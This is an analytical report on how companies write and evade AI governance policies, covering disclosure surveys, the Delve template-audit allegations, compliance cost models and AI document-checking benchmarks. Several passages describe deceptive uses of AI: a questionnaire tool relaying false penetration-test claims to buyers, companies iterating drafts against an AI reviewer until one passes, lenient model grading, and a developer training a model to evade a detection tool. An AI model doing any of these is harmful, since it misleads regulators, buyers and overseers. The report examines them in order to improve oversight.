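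Both studies are now dated, because they describe large technology companies at the start of the rush to release generative AI. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs before or after the interview. Most companies with an AI policy today use AI built by others. The 2025 and 2026 research covers thousands of these companies, but in much less depth, because the researchers mostly counted what companies disclose.

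### How many companies publish a policy, and how many show it at work

Estimates of the share of companies with an AI policy range from 6% to 63%. Most of the difference comes from which companies the researchers counted and whether they surveyed the companies or read their documents.

The highest figure comes from a survey of 130 executives responsible for governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship, conducted by The Conference Board, a business research group, and summarised by Morrison (2026) in *AI Governance*. In it, 63% reported that their companies had company-wide AI principles or a framework. The companies applied these mainly in internal governance or risk frameworks (53%) and staff training (53%), and 44% applied them in system design. The executives were well placed to know whether a policy existed, but less so to know what engineers did with it.

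Researchers who read public documents find fewer policies, especially at smaller companies. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) found that 45% of the S&P 100, a group of very large US companies, had an AI policy or clearly described one. Wenger works for Glass Lewis, which advises investors on shareholder votes. ISS-Corporate found that 24% of the S&P 500 and 6% of the roughly 3,000 companies in the Russell 3000 index disclosed AI frameworks and policies in 2025. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) reports 9% for 3,048 US companies in the two indexes combined.

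Even among the largest companies, an AI policy gives investors only slightly more reason to expect that directors oversee AI. Wenger found that 54% of the S&P 100 disclosed board oversight of AI, and 28% disclosed both oversight and a policy. That is barely more than the 24% or so that would have both by chance if the two were unrelated (45% with a policy × 54% with oversight).

Companies are much more willing to warn investors about AI than to publish rules for it. The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). Lawyers have good reason to prefer warnings, because a warning helps protect the company if something goes wrong, whereas a plaintiff can quote the promises in a published policy against it.

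*Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) is the widest count of what companies disclose about carrying out their policies, covering 2,972 mostly large companies around the world. The share of companies with relevant disclosures falls as the questions move from what they intend to what they do.

| What the company reports | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
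| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any impact assessment of its AI | 28% |
| Ability to trace ethical effects to someone responsible | 15.4% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |

The last row is the most striking, because a company can hardly apply a policy to all its AI systems without a register of them. But the figures cover only what companies publish, and many may keep a register without mentioning it. Companies write strategies partly for outsiders, whereas a register is an internal tool that might help a hacker or a competitor. Some of the gap between 43.7% and 2.7% must therefore come from differences in what companies disclose, but the data don't show how much.

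In The Conference Board's survey, 70% of companies said they aligned their AI governance with NIST's risk framework. In the larger dataset, only 13% of companies publicly named any framework, and 12% of those named NIST's. The two samples differ in many ways, but a gap that large suggests that public documents leave out a good deal of what companies report when asked directly.

Financial companies make up 6% of the sample but 31% of the companies that report a register, which supports the earlier evidence on inspection. Banking supervisors have long expected banks to keep inventories of the statistical models they use, so many banks probably only had to add AI to an existing list.

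Companies that report one safeguard are more likely to report others. Of the 836 companies with any AI impact assessment, 28.7% also report a policy on human oversight. The published totals imply that about 6% of the remaining companies do. This may be because careful companies adopt both safeguards, or because some companies disclose more about what they do.

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO had a language model read each company's annual reports, policies and web pages and fill in a questionnaire, but only where the documents gave an explicit answer. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and the companies could correct or add to their entries. This is a reasonable way to read the documents of 3,000 companies, but it also makes the scores easy to raise. A company could give the questionnaire to a chatbot, have it write a web page that answers every question, and publish the page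 the same afternoon. Analysts might catch a false statement in a spot check, but only if they had more than public documents to check it against.

Small changes in wording can also produce very different figures. In an earlier sample of 1,000 companies from the same project, Thomson Reuters reported that 38% of US companies had published AI policies, four times the share that ISS found. The project favours large companies and draws on more kinds of document than ISS did, which probably explains much of the difference. Anyone quoting a percentage for "companies with an AI policy" should say which companies were included and what counted as a policy.

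### Staff who break the rules

Disclosure data also don't show how employees use AI. The best evidence on that comes from a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG. Nearly half of the employees who used AI at work said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies. Many had put company information into public AI tools, which is probably the first thing a typical policy forbids.

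People tend to under-report their own misconduct, so the true share may be higher. But only about two in five employees said their workplace had any policy or guidance on generative AI, so some respondents may have been guessing about the rules and reported conduct that was allowed.

These violations differ from the problem the ethics staff described at the technology companies, where people with power over a product declined to change it. Here, ordinary employees ignore a rule because a public chatbot saves them an hour and they are unlikely to be caught. A company could probably reduce such violations by giving staff an approved tool that works as well as the public one, rather than by rewriting the policy.

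### Sixteen companies scored on their promises

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven leading AI companies had made eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments had no penalties and no system for checking them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from outside whether the companies had kept them.

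Wang and colleagues first had to turn eight loosely worded commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. One commitment, for example, includes "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children", and they made each of those four phrases a separate indicator. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met. They collected documents up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

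The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Zeros are also least informative here, because the method treats undisclosed conduct as absent, and a company with excellent defences against insiders has good reason not to describe them. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. Some of the companies that scored zero hardly develop models and may have few weights to protect.

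The method can also score companies too high. A company decides what to publish about how it "empowers" its trust and safety team, and the team's members have no chance to respond. The scores can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company gets the same point for a practice it would have adopted anyway. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some conduct is undisclosed and that the commitments' effects are unknown. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that companies report on their progress, for instance after six months.

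An average of 53% therefore means that a patient outsider could find evidence for about half of the companies' promises, not that the companies kept only about half. That is still a poor result for public commitments to a government, since most companies could have published more without revealing secrets.

### Companies that claim more AI than they have

Some companies also exaggerate how much AI they have, a practice called AI washing by analogy with greenwashing. It concerns a company's abilities more than its rules, but it lets researchers compare what companies say with an independent record, a comparison that research on AI policies has so far lacked. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, compared how often Chinese listed firms mentioned AI in their annual reports with how many AI patents they obtained.

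A large software firm will naturally mention AI more than a small brewery, so a raw count of words would be unfair. Xu and colleagues estimated how much each firm should be expected to talk about AI, using an equation that in simplified form is

ln(1 + AI words) = a + b × ln(1 + AI patents) + firm traits + industry + e

The firm traits include size, debt and profitability. The last term, e, is the residual, which is the part of a firm's AI talk that its patents and other traits don't explain. If the equation predicts 20 mentions of AI and the firm makes 60, its residual is positive. The researchers averaged each firm's residuals for the years up to 2020 and classified every firm with an average above zero as AI washing.

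After China's 14th Five-Year Plan made AI a national priority in 2021, borrowing costs rose by 12.5 basis points (0.125 percentage points) more at the AI-washing firms than at the others. The plan included no new penalties for exaggeration, but it gave lenders a reason to examine AI claims more closely. On liabilities of a billion yuan, the difference is 1.25 million yuan a year. The average cost of debt in the sample was 1.69% of liabilities, so the change is noticeable but not disastrous for the firm.

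Before the plan, AI-washing firms paid about 30 to 40 basis points less to borrow than other firms. Afterward, they paid about 10 to 15 basis points less on average. The relative increase in their borrowing costs depended on how much a firm had exaggerated, as measured by its residual. It was 18 basis points for the third with the largest positive residuals and statistically indistinguishable from zero for the third with the smallest.

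The equation can't show that a firm is "AI washing." Some firms will always be above a fitted line, even if every firm is honest, because the line runs through the middle of the data. Patents are also an imperfect record of AI use. A bank that buys AI software and describes it accurately will use many AI words but have no patents. To address part of this problem, Xu and colleagues excluded information technology firms, which often protect their work as trade secrets, and the effect fell only slightly, to 11 basis points. They also found that firms with higher residuals were more likely to receive government innovation subsidies and to be caught breaking regulations later. These links suggest that the measure picks up some deception, but they don't show that any particular firm deceived anyone.

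The explanation is less certain than the change in borrowing costs. The researchers did not observe lenders checking patents but inferred it from where the effect was strongest, such as at firms that financial analysts followed closely. The effect was weaker at firms close to many banks, whose lenders may have known them well enough not to rely on annual reports.

Even so, the result is more encouraging than shareholders' response to unused executive pay plans. Chinese lenders seem to have become harder to impress once they had a reason to check companies' claims and a public record to check them against. Outsiders have a growing reason to check responsible-AI policies, but they have no equivalent of the patent register. They can count how often a company promises human oversight, but they have no public record to compare with that count.

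### Promises that the company can rewrite

When a company's conduct no longer fits its policy, the company can change either one. Rewriting the policy is usually easier, and outsiders wouldn't notice changes to most internal policies. AI developers' safety frameworks are an exception because researchers, journalists and competitors read every new version.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026. The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

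Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful developer would not make the world safer if less careful ones carried on and set the pace. It also said that testing was not yet good enough to show clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had not produced the rules it had hoped would bind everyone. Finally, it argued that a single company could not achieve some of the strictest security measures alone.

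Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever triggering an alarm.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but it applied just as much in 2023, when the company made the promise. Competition was always the most likely reason that a pause would be difficult, and a commitment to pause is informative only if the company keeps it despite that difficulty. The points about testing and government are stronger because they concern things Anthropic could have learned since then. They are better reasons for rewriting the thresholds than for dropping the commitment.

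To Anthropic's credit, it changed the policy openly. A company that wanted only the appearance of safety could have kept the pause clause and quietly interpreted it so that no model ever met the conditions, which would have given critics much less to object to. Meyer and Rowan's theory implies that such openness reduces an organisation's legitimacy. If other developers conclude that vague promises are safer than precise ones, later frameworks will be harder to violate and less informative.

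Anthropic can still decide to slow down, but outsiders now have less to go on in predicting when it will.

Rewriting policies also distorts scores of how well companies keep their promises. A developer that removes its hardest commitment will comply with a larger share of those that remain, even if its conduct stays the same. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring companies against a White House text that the companies could not edit. Anyone who scores a company against its own framework has to keep the old versions and record each deleted promise as a finding.

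## When audit reports are templates too

Customers rarely have the time or access to check whether a supplier follows its own policies. Many ask for an independent auditor's report instead, usually a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report for software sold to American businesses. The report is useful only if the auditor tested the supplier's own controls. In 2026 an anonymous group claimed that hundreds of companies had received reports whose test results came from a template.

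### What a SOC 2 report covers

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2. A SOC 2 report is a form of attestation, and only a licensed accounting firm independent of the company can sign it. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the company's controls are well designed on a given date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

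The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report includes security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. None of the criteria is specific to AI. A company whose hiring software unfairly rejects older applicants could get a clean security report if it controlled access to its servers, trained its staff and dealt with incidents properly.

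Buyers of AI products have practical reasons to ask for a SOC 2 report anyway. These products often take in a customer's emails, code or medical records, so an ordinary data leak is one of the likelier ways they could harm the buyer. Purchasing departments also demand SOC 2 reports from their other software suppliers, and asking an AI company for the same report is easier than inventing a new kind of audit. ISO/IEC 42001 certification does cover AI, but far fewer suppliers have it.

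Different parties are responsible for different parts of the report, and copying is more worrying in some parts than in others.

| Part of the report | Who provides it | What identical text in many reports may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Auditor | Very little, because auditors use standard wording |
| Management's assertion | Company | Very little, because companies usually start from a template |
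| Description of the system | Company | The description may not fit the company |
| List of controls | Company, often with an adviser | The companies may have used the same adviser |
| Tests and results | Auditor | The auditor may not have tested each company separately |

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up that raised $32 million in July 2025, sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2 and similar audits. It promised that AI would cut the work from months to days. In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred of its customers to say that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports had been public and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve told customers that human error had exposed the spreadsheet, that the linked reports were drafts, and that their audits were valid.

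In March 2026 a group of people from companies that had used Delve published *Delve*, an analysis of the leaked files, under the name deepdelver (2026). They accused the company of producing the auditors' conclusions itself and having audit firms sign them without real checks. Delve denies the allegations, saying that it supplies templates and that independent auditors issue the reports.

The files included 494 SOC 2 reports. deepdelver searched them for a sentence about software that scans employees' devices and found it in 493 (99.8%). That figure doesn't measure how similar the reports were overall. The sentence comes from the system description, which is the company's part of the report, and companies may start from a template. The shared sentence would be harmless if all 493 companies had the software.

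The test results are stronger evidence, because only the auditor should write them. All 259 Type II reports among the files had the same note beside the same four controls, stating that the auditor could not test them because nothing had happened that required their use. According to the notes, no company had suffered a security incident, significantly changed its key staff or lost a customer whose data it then had to delete.

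A note like that is normal in one report, since an auditor can't observe the response to an incident that never occurred. It is much less likely to be true of 259 companies at once. Suppose each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers during the audit period. The chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95 to the power of 259, or about one in 590,000. With a 99% chance for each company, it would be about 7%, so the result depends on how many customers these young companies had. But all 259 would also have had to avoid any significant change in key staff during the period, which is unlikely for start-ups.

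The fourth control was cybersecurity insurance. According to the note, the auditor could not test it because no cyber incident had occurred. But an auditor can check that a company has insurance by asking to see the policy. It's hard to see how an auditor who was thinking about this control could have written that note, which appears 259 times.

Some drafts contained the auditor's final verdict and test results before the customer had described its system. One company had replaced the standard description with its own detailed one, yet its report had the same controls, tests and results as the others.

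The best innocent explanation is that these were drafts, and that auditors replaced the placeholder results after doing their tests. One customer told deepdelver that Delve had made this argument on a call. In response, the group compared drafts with the final reports that customers had published. It showed two examples in which the only change was a digital signature, and said the rest were the same. Even an unchanged draft doesn't prove that nobody ran the tests, since an auditor might have run them and found the standard wording accurate. The auditors' working papers would show whether the tests were run, but they are confidential.

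In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve blames a "coordinated, targeted cyberattack" by someone who bought its product under false pretences and stole its data. It also accuses its accusers of fabricating claims and taking data out of context. A theft would reflect badly on them but wouldn't change what the reports contain. Delve adds that policy templates are standard on every compliance platform, which is a fair defence of similar policies but doesn't explain the identical test results.

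In the same statement, Delve apologized for falling short of its own standards while growing quickly. It said it was removing audit firms that did not meet those standards, offering customers free new audits, and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". A company might take these steps if it had done what the group alleges, or if it were innocent and had several hundred worried customers.

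No court appears to have ruled on whether the allegations are true. ComplianceHub lists Delve as a co-defendant in a 2026 federal lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, which hires contractors to help train AI models. The fact that Delve was sued does not show how its reports were made. Delve has also left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that backed it. One of its founders called this "parting ways", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper.

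Even if Delve's customers did nothing wrong, they may be the ones that face lawsuits and regulators if the reports they relied on prove to be flawed, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out.

### Templates were enough

One of the group's complaints was that Delve's product contained hardly any AI. They described it as a "SOC 2 template pack" inside a thin layer of software. By their account, customers accepted the same ten default risks, policies written in advance, and minutes of board meetings that had never taken place. The product did include an AI assistant, which told one of the authors more than half the time that the evidence on the platform was insufficient. (If so, the assistant was stricter than the auditors.)

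Delve replies that, by the group's own account, its AI answered 70% of the questions in a customer's security questionnaire, and that the product runs more than 600 automated tests. But the alleged copying would not have needed AI, since office software could merge names into a standard letter decades before ChatGPT. The leaked spreadsheet held columns of company names and dates, and where someone had typed "sdf" as a test, "sdf" appeared in the report.

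AI mattered more at a later stage, when potential buyers sent questions about security. According to deepdelver, Delve's questionnaire tool took its answers from the company's policies. The policies included a false claim of a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, so buyers received answers saying that the company had commissioned one. It had only run an automated scan. The tool seems to have read the policies correctly, so it gave buyers a false claim that might otherwise have gone unread in a policy.

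The authors admit they knew the policies were inaccurate when they adopted them, but correcting them would have taken a week. When the tool gave buyers false answers, the authors kept their "mouths shut". Some buyers ticked a box without opening the audit report, much as Meyer and Rowan would have expected. Others asked to see the penetration test, and the company lost several deals because it had nothing to show them.

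Using more AI might have protected Delve from this kind of scrutiny. The group found the shared text by searching for exact sentences, including one that was missing the same word in all 259 Type II reports. A language model could have worded every report differently and corrected the grammar. The same four controls would still have been untestable in every report, but people would have noticed only by reading the reports and comparing their results.

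### How accountants look for copied audits

The AICPA was concerned about hurried SOC 2 audits before the group published its analysis. In February 2026 its journal ran an article on how promises of "fast and easy" reports threatened the reports' credibility. Accounting firms inspect one another's work, normally every three years, in a programme called peer review. In May the AICPA sent the reviewers an alert about SOC 2. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) covers the alert but does not mention Delve.

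The AICPA is concerned that some firms rely on compliance platforms instead of designing each audit around the client's own risks. Their audits can end up with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A reviewer can judge such audits "nonconforming", meaning they fail to meet professional standards in some material respect. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or have an outsider review its completed audits.

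A copied audit can look good on its own, so reviewing one file is often not enough, according to the alert. If the timetable looks unreasonably short or there are other signs of trouble, reviewers may select several audits by different partners, often about five, and compare them with one another and with audits from earlier years. Since June, AICPA staff have planned to contact review teams early to help them choose files and reach conclusions.

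A reviewer who reads five files should be able to catch a firm that copies everything, but is less likely to catch one that copies only for the clients who pay least. If a fifth of a large firm's audits share a template and the reviewer picks five at random, the chance of getting at least two that share it, the minimum needed to notice a match, is only 26%. If half the audits share it, the chance is 81%. Reviewers can improve the odds by choosing the audits that the firm finished fastest.

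As with policies, audits can match for innocent reasons. Ten small companies that use the same cloud provider may need almost the same tests, so reviewers need to ask why the audits match. The AICPA suggests comparing sample sizes and procedures. This is harder to evade than a comparison of wording, but a dishonest firm could have an AI system vary those details too. The reviewer would then have to look for evidence that someone had examined the records.

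### When paper costs less than controls

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows when it pays a company to have a policy only on paper. Let d be the cost of the documents and s the further cost of carrying them out. A company that does both pays

d + s

A company with only the documents saves s, but there is a probability q that someone catches it, and it then loses F in fines, lawsuits and cancelled contracts. Its expected cost is

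d + qF

Paper alone is cheaper when s is greater than qF. The cost of the documents, d, appears on both sides and cancels.

Suppose that real controls cost $300,000 and getting caught without them costs $2 million. If the chance of detection is 20%, a company with only documents expects to lose $400,000, so installing the controls saves money. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $200,000, and having only documents is cheaper. The break-even chance is 15%, and making the documents free would not change it.

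Cheap drafting matters to companies that would otherwise have no policy. Suppose a company would lose $350,000 in business without one, and AI cuts the cost of the documents from $160,000 to $10,000.

| Cost of documents | Chance of detection | No policy | Paper only | Real controls | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $160,000 | 10% | $350,000 | $360,000 | $460,000 | No policy |
| $10,000 | 10% | $350,000 | $210,000 | $310,000 | Paper only |
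| $160,000 | 20% | $350,000 | $560,000 | $460,000 | No policy |
| $10,000 | 20% | $350,000 | $410,000 | $310,000 | Real controls |

When detection is weak, cheap drafting leads a company with no policy to adopt one only on paper, but the same saving can make a real programme worthwhile if detection is strong enough. If a company will have a policy anyway, AI can affect its choice between a paper policy and real controls only by changing s, q or F. It might reduce s by doing some of the monitoring, or reduce q by making false documents more convincing.

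The model leaves out the direct benefits of controls. If the controls prevented an average of $150,000 in data breach losses, their net cost would be $150,000, and a 10% chance of detection would be enough to make them worthwhile. This is one reason to expect better compliance with security rules than with fairness rules, since a company bears much of the cost of its own breach, while rejected job applicants bear most of the harm from a biased hiring tool.

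The model also assumes that managers know the odds and whether their controls work, but some of Delve's customers may have believed they had passed a proper audit. Companies' risks of detection are not always separate, either. One leaked spreadsheet put hundreds of companies under suspicion at once, including any that had done the work properly. A company that uses a popular template therefore takes on some of the risk created by its other users.

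### A fuller model of proxy compliance

Companies can influence the chance of detection by deciding what outsiders may see, but the simple model treats that chance as fixed. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) includes this influence in a model of an AI vendor and a customer that uses its system.

The vendor moves first, choosing how easy its system will be to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. The customer buys the system only if it is auditable enough to meet a fixed minimum, such as a certification requirement, and then decides how closely to monitor it. If harm occurs, a regulator can penalise the vendor only if there is usable evidence, which is more likely when the system is easier to audit and the customer monitors it more closely.

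The vendor does only enough to meet the minimum, because going further would cost money and give the regulator more evidence to use against it. The customer monitors the vendor only as much as it benefits from doing so. If switching to another vendor would be very expensive, the customer gains little from discovering a fault, so it monitors less. The vendor anticipates this and spends less on preventing harm. Burnat and Davidson define proxy compliance as the outcome in which the vendor meets the visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

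In simplified notation, the amount by which the vendor reduces the probability of harm is

e = (P / k) × (H + A)

up to the point where no harm is left. P is the size of the penalty, and k measures how quickly the cost of reducing harm rises. H is the pressure on the vendor from evidence that its own disclosures and the customer's monitoring produce, and A is the pressure from independent audits.

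Burnat and Davidson give an example, also with invented numbers, in which the probability of harm would be 0.60 if the vendor did nothing.

| Situation | Reduction by the vendor | Remaining probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is very costly, no independent audits | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Switching is easier, no independent audits | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Switching is easier, strong independent audits | 0.60 | 0 |

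Audits account for nearly all of the effect in the last row. Burnat and Davidson set A at 1, but they calculate that about 0.42 would have been enough to eliminate the harm, even for a customer that could hardly switch.

The cost of producing the documents doesn't affect how much the vendor reduces harm, just as d doesn't in the simple model. But raising the minimum standard of auditability makes the vendor reduce harm further, whereas more documentation has no effect in the simple model. The difference arises because Burnat and Davidson assume that a more auditable system gives a regulator better evidence. That assumption would fit a requirement to keep usable logs, but not a requirement to publish a statement of values.

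AI drafting could weaken the link between documents and evidence. If vendors learned to meet the same minimum with text that is half as informative, their files would look as complete as before. But for a customer so locked in that it does no monitoring, the reduction in harm under the example's formula would fall from 0.18 to about 0.10.

The model has strong assumptions. Its only vendor makes its choices once and has no reputation to protect, and everyone knows how risky the system is. Real vendors compete, and some would probably offer more than the minimum openness to win cautious customers. Burnat and Davidson present their results as hypotheses to test, and their example can't predict how much harm any actual audit rule would prevent.

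They also warn that audits can become a form of proxy compliance, because auditors and the companies they audit may both benefit from appearing rigorous. In the formula, an auditor who signs reports without checking them adds almost nothing to A. If the allegations against Delve are true, its customers' reports are examples of this. The EU will face a similar problem, because the AI Act lets many providers of high-risk systems assess their own conformity. Providers will control the resulting documents, so independent pressure will depend on how often authorities run their own tests.

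### AI systems as checkers

Having people check documents is expensive. Estimates for the AI Act put one compliance assessment at up to two and a half days of work, or about €7,500 per system. If AI systems could check documents well, authorities could check far more companies, which would raise q.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) measures how well they do it, using 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. The systems have eight uses, including exam proctoring, credit scoring and emergency dispatch. Each excerpt covers one of five articles of the AI Act, on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. A language model wrote the excerpts, with instructions to make about a third of the systems compliant and the rest deficient in some way.

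Six people with legal training, among them students and qualified lawyers, assessed the excerpts. Three of them read each excerpt and scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated how realistic the documents were, with a median score of 4 out of 5.

The experts often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One excerpt on credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict expert and one unusually lenient one, and without them the figure rises to 0.786. A company's documents could fail with the strict expert but pass with the lenient one.

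Marino and colleagues then gave ten AI models the same task and compared each model's scores with the experts' median. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, scoring within one point of the median on all but seven of the 120 excerpts. Its weighted kappa was 0.863. Kappa also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighting penalises large errors more than small ones. A median of three scores is easier to match than any one expert's scores because it smooths out individual quirks, so this result does not show that the model was better than the lawyers.

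The weakest model, o3 mini, had a kappa of 0.624. It scored higher than the experts on 54% of excerpts and lower on 2%, so nearly all its errors favoured the company. When the researchers told GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but agreed less with the experts overall. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably agree more closely with the experts.

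Even with higher scores, the benchmark would still differ from real inspection. The fictional systems exist only in the excerpts, so there is no conduct to compare with the text. The model that wrote the excerpts was also told to describe deficient systems, so a careful reader could find the faults. A company that knows its human reviewers approve everything is unlikely to put that in its technical documentation. Marino and colleagues tested whether AI can recognise admitted faults, which is useful for honest companies that have overlooked something, but not whether it can recognise concealed ones.

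They mention that developers could "game" AI reviewers by adjusting their documents to get a better result, but they did not measure this risk. A company could easily do this by asking one AI system to write its documentation and another to score it, then having the first revise the text until the score was high enough. The criticism could help an honest company fix its product, but a dishonest company would change only the documentation.

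A dishonest company gains a large advantage if it can test many drafts on an AI reviewer. Suppose each version of a misleading document has an independent 10% chance of passing. With 20 versions, the chance that at least one passes is 88%. Rewrites of the same document would not be fully independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the attempts cost almost nothing and the company would submit only the version that passed. Few companies could ask a human assessor to read 20 drafts without arousing suspicion.

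Jiang and colleagues found that models from different developers often give similar answers, so a company could practise on a public model even if an authority kept its reviewing model secret and accepted only one submission. Rehearsing would be harder if the authority also asked for the system's logs from dates chosen after the company had submitted its documents.

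## How cheap drafting could strengthen oversight

An honest company that can't afford a lawyer can use AI to draft its governance documents, though a dishonest one can use the same tools to polish its documents until they pass. Many small organisations that adopt a template would otherwise have no policy. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, fewer than half of employees knew of any workplace policy on generative AI.

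Legal drafting can be expensive for a young company. In the podcast *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas estimated that outside lawyers charge around $5,000 to update a privacy policy, and that a start-up typically spends around $55,000 a month on operations. A small change to one document therefore takes about a tenth of a month's budget.

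A template helps most when people would follow a rule if they knew about it. A receptionist at a small clinic who pastes a patient's letter into a chatbot to tidy the grammar may not know this is a problem, and she would learn that from a one-page policy. Research on ethics codes suggests that a template helps much less when someone knows the rule and has a reason to break it. A useful minimum policy is therefore probably a few plain rules and the name of someone to ask.

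Shared formats also help inspectors compare documents and spot gaps, but how much inspectors learn depends on the information the form requires. If 200 organisations fill in the same form, they will write similar sentences under "our commitment to fairness", but their entries for the date of the last bias test, its result and the person who approved it will be facts that differ and that somebody can check.

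### A drug application drafted in four hours

AI drafting could also let experts spend less time writing and more time checking. The most detailed test of this comes from drug development. Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application that summarises its laboratory and animal studies. Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, tested whether AI could draft those summaries. The researchers worked for Weave, which sells the drafting software, and Takeda, the drug company whose files they used. Both companies paid for the study.

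The researchers chose two applications that Takeda's staff had written by hand and the FDA had cleared. One drew on 61 study reports totaling 18,870 pages, and the other on 58 reports totaling 11,425 pages. Weave's software, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, drafted the summaries again from the same reports, and an experienced regulatory writer scored the drafts on seven qualities.

| | First application | Second application |
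|---|---|---|
| Time for the AI draft | 3.7 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Estimated time by hand | about 100 hours | about 100 hours |
| Overall quality score | 70% | 78% |
| Completeness of the toxicology summary | 32% | 59% |
| Emphasis on key findings in toxicology | 7% | 37% |

The time saving of about 97% compares a measured time with an estimate by Takeda's writers, and it excludes the editing that the AI drafts still needed. If an expert spent 50 hours editing each draft, the total time would still fall by nearly half, but nobody measured how long the editing took.

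Scores for factual correctness were above 89% throughout. The drafts were three to five times as long as an expert's, yet they left out essential information. Eser and colleagues report no "critical regulatory errors", which seems to conflict with their detailed findings. They had defined such errors in advance, giving as examples wrongly attributing a "no observed adverse effect" dose and omitting the mandatory analysis of the dose formulations. The drafts omitted that analysis every time, and they gave "no observed adverse effect" doses for test-tube studies, where such figures don't belong.

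Checking a draft like this takes a different skill from writing one. A checker can catch a wrong number by comparing it with its source, but needs a separate list of what the document must contain to notice a missing analysis. That list is a kind of template. Newer models would probably omit less. Takeda did not submit the AI drafts to the FDA, so it is unknown whether the agency would have found them easier or harder to review.

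### Cheaper compliance and stricter rules

If AI can do compliance work this quickly, opponents of regulation lose one of their main arguments. Ohm (2025) makes the boldest version of this case in *Toward Compliance Zero*, predicting that AI will push compliance costs so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most rules as no burden. He finds that the EU's AI Act mostly requires reading, summarising and report-writing, which language models do well. Small firms would no longer be at a disadvantage, and legislators could consider stricter rules on their merits.

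Ohm defines the compliance burden as paperwork and due diligence. He leaves out the cost of changing practice, such as a police force's cost of replacing a banned facial recognition system. Under the simple model of detection and fines, a company has reason to write a policy without following it because it avoids that second cost. Ohm's argument could therefore justify more rules without making companies any more likely to follow them.

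O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, include tasks that reduce risk directly. They expect AI systems to run safety tests on other AI systems, attack them to find weaknesses and watch for security incidents. This could change conduct, because a company that skips a test costing $1 million might run it for $10,000. (Cullen O'Keefe used those figures in the podcast, as an illustration.)

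The two usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they propose a bargain. Legislators would pass a rule now, but it would take effect only when AI could do the compliance work cheaply, a condition they call an "automatability trigger". In their example, a law forbids the unauthorised export of models that would make it much easier for an amateur to engineer a pathogen. The law takes effect one month after the US secretary of commerce finds that a tool exists to identify the models it covers. The tool must have false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 1% each, cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to every firm on fair terms, and produce a summary that a person can review.

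When dangerous models are rare, even a tool with a 1% error rate can be wrong about many of the models it flags. Suppose that 10 models out of 1,000 are dangerous. The tool would flag nearly all of those 10, but also about 10 of the 990 harmless ones, so about half of the flagged models would be harmless. Human reviewers could clear those. The missed models are a bigger worry, because a developer might deliberately train a model to evade the tool. O'Keefe and Frazier also point out that a malicious developer could use the tool's verdicts to train a model to engineer pathogens.

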